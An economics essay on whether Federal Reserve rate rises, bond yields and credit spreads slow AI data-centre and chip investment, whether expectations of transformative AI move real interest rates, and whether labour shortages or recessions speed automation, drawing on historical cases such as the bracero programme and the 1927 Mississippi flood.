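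In 2023, the hyperscalers could pay for their investment with cash from their own operations, but by the third quarter of 2026 they no longer could. Higher rates now raise the cost of building at the present pace, as well as the return the companies give up by spending their cash.

### Can the Fed cool the AI boom?

The Fed left its interest rate unchanged in June 2026, at Kevin Warsh's first meeting as chair. Some officials worried that AI construction would keep pushing up prices, while others expected cheaper energy to bring inflation down, according to Axios' *Fed saw "upside risks" to inflation, disagreed on rate path* (2026).

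In September 2026 the Fed raised its interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to a range of 3.75% to 4%. EY's *FOMC Meeting, September 15-16* (2026) reports that Warsh cited a strengthening economy, inflation above the Fed's 2% target, and geopolitical tension. The median forecast among Fed officials put the rate at 4.1% at the end of both 2026 and 2027 and at 3.6% at the end of 2029. If that forecast is right, many companies that review their required returns only about every five years will never react to this period of higher rates.

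The Fed voted ten to two in October to hold the rate steady. Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack voted for another quarter-point rise, according to Rugaber's *Fed minutes* (2026). Consumer prices were then about 3.6% higher than a year earlier, on the measure quoted in Free Press Journal's *US Fed Rate Hike* (2026).

AI had become part of the case for higher rates. *'Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that many officials at the Federal Reserve's October meeting thought demand for AI equipment was straining supply and making consumer technology more expensive, and that several saw the pressure spreading to other industries. Some of those who preferred to wait wanted to see whether demand for AI investment would last, according to a Chinese report on the minutes, *美联储10月会议纪要：几乎所有官员认为仍需进一步加息* (东方财富网, 2026).

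Several observers think higher interest rates will hardly affect AI companies. Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, called AI-related demand "largely beyond the Fed's reach". EY's economists described AI investment as largely insensitive to interest rates. Hoffman (2026), in *The AI boom doesn't answer to the Fed*, pointed out that the largest AI companies were still borrowing as rates rose.

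Higher interest rates appear to add little to the cost of AI investment. If a company that had been borrowing at 5% faced the full September rise in rates, its yearly cost for a chip that lasts five years would increase by 0.7%. Companies issued $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026, up to October. An extra percentage point of interest on that debt would cost $6.8 billion a year. That is less than 1% of the hyperscalers' planned capital expenditure for 2026, although borrowers would owe the extra interest every year until they repaid the debt.

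Housing responds much more strongly to interest rates. A rise from 5% to 7% adds about 24% to the payments on a 30-year mortgage, and Rugaber reports that home sales fell sharply as mortgage rates passed 7%. At the October meeting, officials also noted that AI investment was strong while spending on housing and other purchases sensitive to interest rates was weak.

But hyperscalers borrow for many years at a time, so long-term bond yields matter more to them than the Fed's overnight rate. Yields on government bonds maturing in two to ten years rose by about 0.35 percentage points in the weeks before the September meeting, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026). That increase adds about 1% to the yearly cost of the chip and 3.5% to that of the power plant. Market commentators thought the AI companies' own borrowing had contributed to the rise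 in yields.

Inflation may have slightly increased AI investment. If a company keeps requiring a 12% return while expected inflation rises from 2% to 3%, the return it requires after inflation falls from about 10% to about 9%. Gormsen and Huber found that companies with more rigid required returns invested more when expected inflation rose. The effect was probably small in September 2026, because investors still expected inflation to return to about 2% in the longer term.

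Higher interest rates are more likely to slow AI investment through the share market. EY thought they would have little effect on it except by increasing the risk of a fall in share prices. No such fall had happened in the months before September. The Fed's minutes record that shares had become cheaper relative to profits during 2026, but profits and profit forecasts had grown enough to raise prices anyway. Because share prices depend on those forecasts, a disappointing year for AI revenue would do more harm if interest rates were high than if they were low.

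Donovan's argument also implies that higher rates could hurt AI companies indirectly. If their spending keeps pushing up prices and does not respond to rates, the Fed has to slow the rest of the economy more. He thought that offsetting oil prices and AI demand would take "near-recessionary conditions" in the parts of the economy that do respond. Many businesses there buy AI services, and those that pay by usage could cut back long before higher interest costs noticeably affected hyperscalers.

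### What do the weaker borrowers show?

Neocloud bonds yielded 17.5% by early December. At that rate, a neocloud that borrows the full price of a five-year chip must earn $31.62 a year on every $100 to repay the loan, before running costs. A hyperscaler paying 5% must earn $23.10. The neocloud therefore has to charge considerably more for the same computing, accept a loss, or stop buying chips.

The calculation somewhat overstates how much neoclouds' costs rise, because they also use shareholders' money and cheaper secured loans. Still, a 20% increase in yearly cost cancels more than six months of improvement in computing per dollar, compared with two months for the borrower whose rate rises from 5% to 7%.

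The Fed's quarter-point rise can directly explain only a small part of the increase from 10%, the yield on CoreWeave's bonds in July, to 17.5%. Most of it came from credit spreads widening in the autumn sell-off. Tight monetary policy can also widen spreads, but Ma and Zimmermann found that an unexpected one-point rise increased the part of corporate spreads not explained by default risk by no more than 10 basis points. Neoclouds are surely more sensitive than the ordinary companies in that average, but the effect is tiny compared with the 557-basis-point rise in the typical neocloud's spread over three months. Lenders were mainly worried about whether the neoclouds would repay them.

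Data-centre projects are in between. Their spreads widened by 118 basis points, which adds about 12% to the yearly cost of a 25-year building if the developer previously borrowed at 5%. The September rise would add only about 2.5%. A modest increase in rates hurts developers more than chip buyers, because developers put so much of their money into assets that take decades to pay for themselves.

Trouble at the weaker companies could also slow the stronger ones that rent from them. If neoclouds stopped expanding, Microsoft could afford to buy the chips they would have bought, but it would still need data centres to put them in. The length of the delay would depend on how many half-finished data centres it could take over.

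The Fed might cut rates if AI investment faltered. Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, estimated that such investment accounted for roughly 65% of American economic growth over the previous three quarters, or somewhat less after subtracting imported equipment. In late November Axios argued that because growth depended so much on AI investment, the troubles in AI shares and debt mattered for the Fed's decisions, according to Political Wire's *AI Investment Wobbles Inform Monetary Policy Decisions* (2026).

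With inflation well above 2%, the Fed has less freedom to cut interest rates than it would in an ordinary slump. Cuts would also do little for the companies in the most financial trouble. If a one-point cut lowered a neocloud's borrowing rate from 17.5% to 16.5%, the yearly cost of its chips would fall by only about 2%.

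## Does the prospect of transformative AI itself push interest rates up?

Interest rates affect how fast companies can build AI, but expectations about AI may also affect interest rates. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer them a higher real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. A bond that pays 5% when investors expect 2% inflation has a real rate of about 3%.

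### Why would expected growth raise the real rate?

The standard answer goes back to a theory of saving that the British mathematician Frank Ramsey published in 1928. A household that lends money spends less now so that it can spend more later. An extra dollar matters less to a household when it is richer, so a household that expects to be much richer next year will lend only at a high interest rate.

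In the usual formula, an extra dollar is worth *C^(−θ)* to a household that consumes *C*. The number *θ* measures how reluctant the household is to let its spending vary from year to year. If *ρ* is its impatience and *r* is the real rate, the household is content with its present saving when:

*C₀^(−θ) = C₁^(−θ) × (1 + r) / (1 + ρ)*

If consumption grows at a rate *g*, then *C₁* is (1 + *g*) times *C₀*, and the equation becomes 1 + *r* = (1 + *ρ*)(1 + *g*)^*θ*. For modest rates this is very close to the Ramsey rule:

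*r = ρ + θ × g*

The real interest rate equals impatience plus *θ* times expected growth. If everyone expects to be richer in the future, they all want to borrow now, but they cannot all borrow from each other. The rate therefore rises until they are willing to wait.

A yearly risk of human extinction, *δ*, works like extra impatience, because savings are useless in a year that nobody lives to see:

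*r = ρ + δ + θ × g*

The table assumes impatience of 1% and a *θ* of 1.

| Expected growth | Yearly risk of extinction | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 3% |
| 2% | 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 0 | 11% |
| 10% | 1% | 12% |
| 30% | 0 | 31% |

A disaster that people expect to survive has the opposite effect, since they would want savings to live on afterwards.

### What did low rates imply about AI?

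In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) used this rule to infer what investors believed. They defined transformative AI as technology that either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. Either prospect should push long-term real rates far above their usual level. In an earlier forum post, they pointed out that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating its likelihood.

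They preferred bonds to the share prices of AI companies because a boom and a catastrophe would push share prices in opposite directions. Even a boom might not raise share prices, since investors would discount the higher profits at a higher rate. The winning company might also not be publicly traded, or a government might seize its profits.

Their evidence comes from inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, and from a wider set of ordinary bonds combined with professional forecasts for up to 89 countries. When forecasters raised their estimate of a country's ten-year growth by one percentage point, its real rate typically rose by about half a point, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1. At half a point per point of growth, a jump in expected growth from 2% to 10% would raise real rates by about four points, rather than the eight in the table.

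The direction of the effect seems fairly well established, but changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the changes in real rates. Chow and colleagues also excluded cases where the growth forecast moved more than half a point between surveys, to avoid periods of extreme volatility. Applying their results to a jump of eight points therefore means extrapolating far beyond the changes they studied.

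The evidence on how people would respond to extinction risk has to come from studies of individuals. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives, and Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people save and invest less when they expect a shorter life, but they cannot show how a whole economy would respond to a shared threat.

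Low rates are also compatible with a modest chance of transformative AI. Suppose growth will be 2% for ten years, and investors see some chance that it will be 10% for the following twenty. A bond that pays $1 after thirty years is worth 41 cents today if growth stays at 2% and 9 cents if it rises to 10%. The bond's price is the average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities.

| Chance of the boom | Real yield on a 30-year bond |
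|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 8.3% |

A 10% chance of a boom adds only about 0.3 percentage points to interest rates, which an ordinary change in government borrowing could easily hide. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors were not confident of a boom, but investors may still have thought one was possible.

### Why might investors expect a boom without rates rising?

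An even chance of a boom gives a yield of 4.7%, a full point below the midpoint between 3.0% and 8.3%. Households save more than they would if growth were certain to be average, because they would badly need the money if the boom never came. Economists call this precautionary saving. When growth varies randomly from year to year, it lowers the rate by half of *θ*² times the variance of growth:

*r = ρ + θ × g − ½ × θ² × variance*

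In ordinary times the last term is tiny. But if AI raised the standard deviation of yearly growth to 20 percentage points, the term would lower the interest rate by two percentage points with a *θ* of 1, and by eight with a *θ* of 2.

Unequal gains could lower rates further. Rates depend on how much richer the people who buy bonds expect to become, and they may not be the people who profit from AI. An office worker with impatience of 1% who expects AI to reduce her spending by 1% a year would lend at a real rate of zero. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) cites a model by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, in which AI automates most human labour. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.

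Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), modelled the opposite result. In it, households race to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, and interest rates rise. The newsletter publisher Blockworks reports that the model produced a rate of 16%, and quotes Maresca as writing that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". That range is so wide that theory alone cannot settle whether rates would rise or fall.

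Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI mainly produces new things worth buying, such as treatments for ageing, an extra dollar could remain valuable to people who are already rich, so they would keep saving. Chow and colleagues accept this exception, but note that a risk of extinction would still raise rates.

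Many large bondholders pay little attention to such forecasts. A pension fund may buy long-term bonds because it has promised to pay pensions in thirty years, whatever its managers think of AI. Investors who do expect a boom could correct the price by betting against bonds. They would borrow a long-term bond, sell it, and buy it back more cheaply after yields rise. If the real yield on a twenty-year bond that makes a single payment at the end rose from 3% to 6%, its price would fall by 44%.

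Such a bet can fail even if the forecast is right. The investor has to pay to borrow the bond, perhaps for years, and must find more cash if yields fall first. The winnings are worthless if humanity goes extinct, and they matter less after a boom because everyone is rich. But the bet pays off as soon as other investors come to share the forecast, which could happen long before the technology arrives. These limits probably weaken the signal from bond prices without removing it. In the Mercatus Center's *Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, an interview recorded in March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

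### How did bond yields react to new AI models?

If investors take transformative AI seriously, news about it should move bond yields. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tested this on 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. They measured how US government bond yields changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after, and repeated this with 30 days on each side. They also drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years to see what chance alone would produce.

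Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before a model's release, perhaps because outside experts often had early access.

After a correction for testing many bonds at once, chance would produce changes this large about 4% of the time for the shorter window and 13% for the longer one. A stricter test, which shifted the yield data forwards and backwards against the release dates, gave 8% and 15%. This is reasonable evidence that yields fell over a few weeks, but weak evidence that the fall lasted.

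Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict when general AI will arrive. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which the forecast date moved closer, and hardly changed around the other 13. Good news about AI progress therefore seems to have lowered real rates, the opposite of what the Ramsey rule predicts if AI brings growth for everyone.

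If the estimates are taken literally and *θ* is 2, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 or 2.9 points, respectively. Andrews and Farboodi found such large changes in belief surprising and considered other explanations.

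One explanation, from Maresca, is that AI takes income from the people who buy bonds. Another, from the economist Ricardo Caballero, is that AI enriches wealthy investors, who save much of their gains, partly in bonds. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) suggests instead that faster growth would bring in more tax, making government debt safer. If so, insurance against an American default should have become cheaper around the releases, but its price showed no clear pattern.

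*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) gives some support to the unequal-gains explanation. It found that yields rose around the release of models that anyone can download, perhaps because free models might spread the gains more widely. But this is only one possible interpretation, and none of the explanations accounts for why yields did not rise after disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that even those releases were mildly good news, because on average they slightly raised the Metaculus forecast that human-level AI would arrive by 2040.

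### Does AI borrowing compete for savings?

AI can also raise interest rates even if nobody expects it to transform the economy. Companies that build data centres compete with governments and home buyers for savings. If demand for savings grows faster than supply, borrowers have to offer a higher return. Neel Kashkari, president of the Minneapolis Federal Reserve, made this argument in October 2025, according to Reuters' *Fed's Kashkari says he's skeptical AI is replacing workers* (2025). He expected investment in data centres to push up borrowing costs even if the central bank cut its short-term rate.

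AI investment is large enough to affect interest rates. Five companies' capital expenditure may approach $1 trillion by 2027, compared with about $5.5 trillion for all private investment in the United States, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026). But total private investment has stayed at about the same share of the economy since 2018, because spending on housing has fallen. So far, AI companies have used savings that might have paid for homes and have not greatly increased total demand for savings.

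If AI borrowing affected lenders as a lasting government deficit does, it would raise long-term real interest rates by about half a percentage point. This rough calculation uses Thomas Laubach's estimate, cited in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026), that these rates rise by about 0.25 percentage points when the projected deficit grows by 1% of GDP. Companies issued $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026, up to October, which is about 2% of American GDP. The true effect is probably smaller, because investors may expect AI borrowing to slow and because weak housing investment has freed some of the savings. The federal deficit, at about 6% of GDP, is nearly three times as large as this AI borrowing.

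### Could AI lower interest rates by lowering inflation?

Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, has argued that AI will make goods and services cheaper to produce and so hold down inflation. The central bank could then keep rates lower without the economy overheating. Stephen Miran, a former governor, made a similar case.

Some Federal Reserve officials expect AI to raise the neutral rate, often written *r**, which is the real interest rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, has said that companies will want more capital to take advantage of AI, while households that expect higher wages will save less. He raised his estimate of the neutral rate modestly in 2025. Philip Jefferson, the vice-chair, thought a lasting rise in productivity growth would probably increase the neutral rate "at least temporarily", according to Bloomberg's *Fed sees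 AI lifting neutral interest rate* (2026).

Much of this disagreement is about timing. Companies buy equipment and shareholders spend their gains as soon as they expect AI to pay off, but the extra output comes later. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, argues that the central bank may need higher rates in the meantime, according to Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026). *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?*, from the St. Louis Fed, tested a version of this argument in a standard model of the American economy and found that inflation could rise when people in the model learned that productivity would soon be much higher.

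Barr and Goolsbee have the better case for 2026. The Minneapolis Fed found that AI was raising demand and some prices, with no clear evidence yet that it was reducing inflation. Warsh could still be right about a later stage, once enough companies use AI to produce more. But lower inflation would not necessarily make AI cheaper to finance, because if inflation and interest rates both fall by one percentage point, the real rate stays the same.

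### Why did real yields rise in 2026?

Long-term real yields rose a long way. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that by August the yield on 30-year American inflation-linked bonds was around 3%, close to its highest in 18 years, and ten-year real yields in Britain and Germany were around their highest in more than a decade. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that the rise in ten-year American yields between late February and late September came mostly from real yields rather than expected inflation.

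With impatience of 1% and a *θ* of 1, a real rate of 3% corresponds to expected growth of 2%, which is ordinary. Yields would have to be much higher to suggest that investors were confident of transformative AI.

Investors and analysts told Robertson that AI companies' bond sales and heavy government borrowing were leading causes of the rise. They also cited strong growth, expected increases in central bank rates, and the end of central banks' bond purchases. Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, attributed the rise mainly to the American budget deficit. He argued that companies were drawing on other people's savings far less than during the internet boom around 2000, while government borrowing was large by historical standards.

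Two falls in AI shares and bonds can help test these explanations. The ordinary ten-year yield dropped by 0.09 percentage points to 5.10% on 15 October, the day after CoreWeave's bonds plunged, even though two reports had shown higher inflation than expected (Yardeni, 2026, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*). This drop fits the idea that AI had been holding yields up. But investors also buy government bonds when they fear a slowdown, so yields could have fallen whatever had pushed them up before.

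Long-term yields barely moved in the larger sell-off after the November elections. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, took this as evidence that AI borrowing had not caused their earlier rise. This evidence is weaker than he suggests, because the elections may also have changed how much investors expected the government to borrow.

Christensen and Rudebusch looked at a longer period, using four estimates of the neutral rate based on bond prices. All four rose by about one percentage point from their lows in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025. However, their changes in the three days around each of 26 AI model releases added up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government budgets accounted for about 20% of the rise, and the days around Federal Reserve meetings accounted for none of it.

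This is further evidence that excitement about new models does not raise real rates. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of AI borrowing, which builds up gradually rather than on a particular date. The data also end before the record bond sales of 2026. AI borrowing probably contributed to this year's rise in rates, but government borrowing looks like the larger cause, and nobody has convincingly separated their effects.

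### Can belief in rapid growth slow it down?

If expecting an AI boom raises real interest rates, it also makes the boom more expensive to finance. Matt King, founder of the research firm Satori Insights, told clients that real yields would keep rising "until they choke off the borrowing which has been driving them", according to Robertson.

If confidence in a boom raised an AI company's borrowing rate from 5% to 10%, the yearly payment on a chip that lasts five years would rise by 14%. Less than five months of improvement in computing per dollar would offset that increase. The yearly payment on a power plant that lasts 25 years would rise by 55%.

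Higher rates would slow AI investment but would be unlikely to stop it. A company that expects an AI boom also expects to earn more, so it can afford a higher rate. Borrowers who don't expect to gain from the boom would cut back first, as home buyers already have. AI investment would slow most if lenders were more confident of the boom than the companies were, or if government borrowing pushed rates up at the same time.

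AI could also push interest rates down. In Caballero's account, AI makes wealthy people richer, their savings lower rates, and cheaper borrowing supports more investment in AI. In Maresca's unequal economy, the extra return that shareholders demand above the safe rate rises from 6% to more than 20%, so AI companies that can borrow would benefit much more than those that must raise money from shareholders. For $100 of chips that last five years, a hyperscaler that could borrow at 1% would pay about $21 a year, while a lab that had to raise the money from shareholders at 20% would need to earn about $33 a year.

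## Do labour shortages and high wages speed up automation?

AI companies can repay their investors only if other businesses buy what they sell, and many businesses buy AI to do work that employees would otherwise do. Expensive labour should therefore speed up AI development. According to the theory of induced innovation, firms invent ways to use less of whatever has become scarce or expensive. John Hicks proposed the theory in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). Thirty years later, the historian H. J. Habakkuk used it to explain why nineteenth-century American manufacturers mechanised faster than British ones. American workers were harder to find and cost more, so replacing one with a machine saved more money.

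The economic historian Robert Allen makes a similar argument about the Industrial Revolution. The spinning jenny spread quickly in Britain, where wages were high, and slowly in France and India, where it saved too little in wages to be worth buying.

### When does scarce labour hold technology back?

A shortage of workers can also discourage new technology, because it leaves fewer people to use it and lower profits to pay for it. Daron Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, worked out which effect is stronger. The answer depends on the marginal product of labour, the extra output that one more worker brings. If output *Y* depends on labour *L* and the level of technology *θ*, scarcity encourages better technology when:

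*∂²Y / ∂L∂θ < 0*

A shortage of workers speeds up technological progress only if better technology reduces the extra output that one more worker brings. If better technology increases that output, the shortage slows progress down.

Suppose a coding assistant costs a company $1 million to introduce and raises each programmer's output by $10,000 a year. A company with 200 programmers recovers the cost in six months, while one that can find only 80 needs fifteen months. A shortage of programmers therefore makes the assistant less attractive. An AI agent that writes software by itself, by contrast, is worth most to a company that cannot hire programmers.

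Acemoglu gives a numerical example in which technology, measured from 0 to 1, moves tasks from workers to machines. At a wage of 4, technology settles at 0.75. A minimum wage of 5 raises it to 0.80 and cuts employment by almost half. The numbers come from a formula chosen for convenience, not from data, but the example illustrates how a large rise in wages can destroy many jobs while adding only a little automation.

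The condition is harder to meet than Habakkuk's story suggests. In the Cobb-Douglas production function, the most common one in textbooks, output is *H(θ) × L^α*, where *L* is the number of workers and *θ* is technology. One more worker adds *α × H(θ) × L^(α−1)*. Better technology raises *H*, so it always makes an extra worker more valuable, and labour scarcity always holds technology back. Models in which machines take over whole tasks are much more likely to meet the condition.

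Wages have risen enormously over the past two centuries, which suggests that technology has mostly made workers more valuable. Acemoglu points out that this is compatible with induced innovation, because past inventions can have raised wages even if the next machine a firm buys replaces someone. He also thinks that whether technology replaces workers or makes them more valuable can differ between periods and industries. AI probably does both, since companies sell it both as an assistant to workers and as a substitute for them.

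Even when high wages lead firms to use more machines, the economy may not become more productive. If every firm already uses the technology that gives it the most output for its cost, a small change in technology caused by higher wages cannot make it better off. Higher wages raise productivity only if firms were using too little technology to begin with, for example because its supplier charged a monopoly price.

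### When does a company replace a worker?

The task model describes the decision inside a single firm. It breaks production into tasks and lets either a person or a machine do each one. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, write the rule for a task that a machine is able to do as:

*automate if W / A > P*

Here *W* is the wage, *A* is how much a worker produces compared with a machine, and *P* is the cost of the machine. The firm automates when the machine's cost per unit of work is lower than the worker's.

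A customer-service worker who costs $30 an hour and handles six cases an hour costs $5 a case. If an AI system can handle a case for $1.50, the worker would be cheaper only at less than $9 an hour. With a gap this wide, ordinary changes in pay affect how long the company takes to recover the cost of switching, but not which option is cheaper.

Suppose the company handles a million cases a year and must spend $5 million connecting the AI to its records, testing it and paying severance. The AI saves $3.50 a case, or $3.5 million a year, so the company gets its money back in 1.4 years.

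| Case | Yearly saving | Payback |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $3.5 million | 1.4 years |
| Wages rise 10% | $4.0 million | 1.3 years |
| Wages fall 10% | $3.0 million | 1.7 years |
| Number of cases falls 10% | $3.15 million | 1.6 years |
| Number of cases halves | $1.75 million | 2.9 years |
| Staff must redo one case in five | $2.5 million | 2.0 years |

A fall in wages lengthens the payback slightly more than the same percentage fall in the number of cases. A 10% pay cut reduces a saving of $3.50 by 50 cents, or 14%. But in a recession, employers usually lay people off rather than cut their pay, while orders can collapse. Wages would have to fall by 35% to lengthen the payback as much as losing half the cases does. In a severe slump, lost demand is therefore likely to discourage automation more than cheaper labour does.

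The last row of the table suggests that the AI's quality matters more than either. If the system fails on a fifth of its cases, removing those failures shortens the payback period as much as a 25% wage rise would. Few labour shortages raise pay that much in a year or two, and AI models have been improving quickly.

### What happened when workers became scarce?

The broadest evidence comes from ageing populations. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared the spread of industrial robots in 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. They measured ageing as the expected change from 1990 to 2025 in the ratio of workers over 56 to workers aged 21 to 55, the group that does most of the manual work in factories. A rise of ten percentage points in that ratio was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand industrial workers, compared with an average increase of about three robots per thousand over the period.

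Ageing alone accounted for about 35% of the variation in robot adoption between countries. By 2014 the United States had 8.4 robots per thousand industrial workers, Germany had 17.1 and South Korea had 19.7. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that if the United States had been ageing like Germany, the gap between it and Germany would have been half as large.

Robots might instead have caused some of the ageing, for example by discouraging young people from immigrating. To rule this out, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates between 1950 and 1985, long before the robots arrived, and got a very similar result. Current and expected ageing also predicted robot adoption, while past ageing did not. Countries that were ageing quickly patented and exported more automation technology too, so labour scarcity seems to have encouraged people to invent this technology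 as well as buy it.

This is strong evidence about robots, but it may not carry over to AI. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no link between ageing and computers, or between ageing and machine tools that still need an operator. In their model, older workers specialise in services and support work, so an ageing country runs short of welders long before it runs short of office staff. Much of the work AI does best is office work. Ageing could therefore do less to promote AI than it did to promote robots, at least until AI-controlled robots become cheap.

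A sudden loss of workers is a clearer test than gradual ageing. From 1942 the bracero programme brought Mexican men to American farms on seasonal contracts. The US government ended it in 1964, hoping to raise the pay of American farm workers. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2018) compares states that had relied on braceros to different degrees before almost half a million of them were excluded. If farms had kept using the same methods, wages should have risen most in the states that lost the most workers.

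Clemens and colleagues found no detectable effect on wages or employment. They also ruled out the wage rise that theory predicts when technology stays the same. They attribute this partly to farmers adopting methods that needed less labour and partly to farmers switching crops.

Tomatoes are the best-known case. California's growers went from picking almost all their canning tomatoes by hand in 1964 to picking almost none that way by the end of the decade. They could switch that quickly because researchers at the University of California had already developed a mechanical harvester and a tougher tomato to go with it. Where no suitable machine existed, farmers had to grow less or plant something else. The bracero case is good evidence that a shortage of workers can bring a finished technology into use within a few years, but much weaker evidence that a shortage produces new technology that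 quickly.

The Mississippi flood of 1927 gives similar evidence over a longer period. The river flooded 26,000 square miles, mostly farmland that Black labourers and sharecroppers worked for white landowners. Landowners and officials forced refugees to work and kept them in relief camps by violence, and many of the workers then left for good. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) compared flooded and unflooded land across 163 counties. Between 1920 and 1930, the Black share of the population fell by 14% in flooded counties relative to the others.

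Farms in flooded counties mechanised slowly. In 1930 their equipment was worth about as much as that in comparable counties. By 1940 equipment in a completely flooded county was worth between 46% and 81% more, depending on which other differences Hornbeck and Naidu took into account. The number of mules and horses had also recovered, so farmers were doing more than replacing drowned animals with tractors. Unflooded counties near other large southern rivers had no similar increase in equipment.

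Hornbeck and Naidu think the flood was too small to make anyone invent new machines. Farmers adopted existing technology, and bought more after others had developed the mechanical cotton picker. Landowners did not profit much from being forced to modernise, since the value of their land did not jump. This suggests that trying hard to keep their workers had been in their interest. A labour shortage can therefore speed up automation even when it is bad for the firms that automate.

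### Do recessions speed up automation?

Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020) that essentially all the loss of routine jobs in the United States over about 35 years happened during downturns. Routine jobs, such as bookkeeping and assembly work, follow set procedures. Because these jobs did not come back, total employment recovered slowly after the recessions of 1991, 2001 and 2008–09. Induced innovation alone would instead predict less automation during a recession, because workers are easier to find.

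One possible reason is that reorganising costs less when business is slow. In the customer-service example, suppose $2 million of the $5 million set-up cost is business lost while staff learn and test the new system. In a slump, staff would have time to spare, so that part of the cost might disappear. The system would then pay for itself in less than 1.4 years unless the number of cases fell by more than 40%. A mild recession could therefore speed up automation and a deep one could delay it, but a company would still need to find the other $3 million to benefit.

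Hershbein and Kahn, in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, looked for direct signs of such a reorganisation in nearly all the job vacancies that American employers posted online before and after the recession of 2008–09. Employers in the cities that the recession hit hardest raised their skill requirements more than employers elsewhere, and the requirements were still higher at the end of 2015. The cities and firms where requirements rose also invested more in equipment. Requirements rose most in routine office jobs, where relative wages rose too.

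If recessions concentrate these changes in a short period, many workers' skills lose value at the same time. According to the Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?*, Hershbein and Kahn think this makes it harder for workers to adjust than a gradual change would.

Employers may simply have been choosier because many good applicants were looking for work. In *Upskilling* (2020), Alicia Sasser Modestino, Daniel Shoag and Joshua Ballance found evidence that employers ask for more education and experience when workers are plentiful. That surely explains part of the increase, but it is a less convincing explanation for requirements that stayed high for six years and went together with new equipment.

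Jaimovich and Siu's result is more open to question. Christopher Foote and Richard Ryan pointed out in *Labor-Market Polarization over the Business Cycle* (2015) that many middle-skill workers have jobs in construction and manufacturing, which shrink in every recession whatever happens to technology. In *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (2017), Graetz and Michaels examined 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011 and found that industries with more routine work, or more exposure to robots, did not regain jobs more slowly than others after the recent recessions.

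Graetz and Michaels tested how fast jobs came back, so their evidence does not contradict the finding that American firms shed routine jobs in downturns. But it makes it unlikely that automation causes jobless recoveries everywhere. The United States may be different because its employers can dismiss people more easily. Hershbein and Kahn's evidence is more relevant to AI because it covers routine office work and the companies that bought the equipment, though it covers only one recession, and most of the technology firms adopted then was already familiar.

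### How far had AI spread by late 2026?

Many more people have tried AI at work than depend on it. About a quarter of American businesses use it, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup surveyed employees rather than businesses for *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), and McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* covers AI's effect on profits.

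| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| American businesses that use AI | About 25% |
| Computing and publishing businesses that use AI | Over 60% |
| American employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| American employees who use AI at work every day | 16% |
| Companies that report any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% |

The share of employees using AI can be twice the share of businesses using it, because large firms employ many people and are more likely than small ones to use AI, and because some employees use it without being told to. McKinsey's 37% had not risen since its previous survey, which is surprising given how much the models improved that year. This suggests that many companies have bought AI without changing how they work.

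Computing firms pay high wages, so their lead in adopting AI fits the theory of induced innovation. But AI is also unusually good at writing code, which would explain the lead even if programmers' wages were low. Construction firms and care homes often struggle to find staff, but chatbots can't do physical work such as laying bricks or lifting patients. So far, AI's capabilities seem to explain its spread across industries better than labour shortages do.

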